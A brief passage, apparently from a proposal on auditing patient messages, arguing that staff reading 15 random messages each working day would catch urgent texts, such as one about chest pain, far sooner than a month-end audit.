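Checking a sample of messages daily instead of monthly would also get help to patients sooner. A month-end audit might find a text about chest pain that is three weeks old. If staff read 15 randomly chosen messages each working day, they would cover about 300 a month and could phone a patient who needed help the same day.
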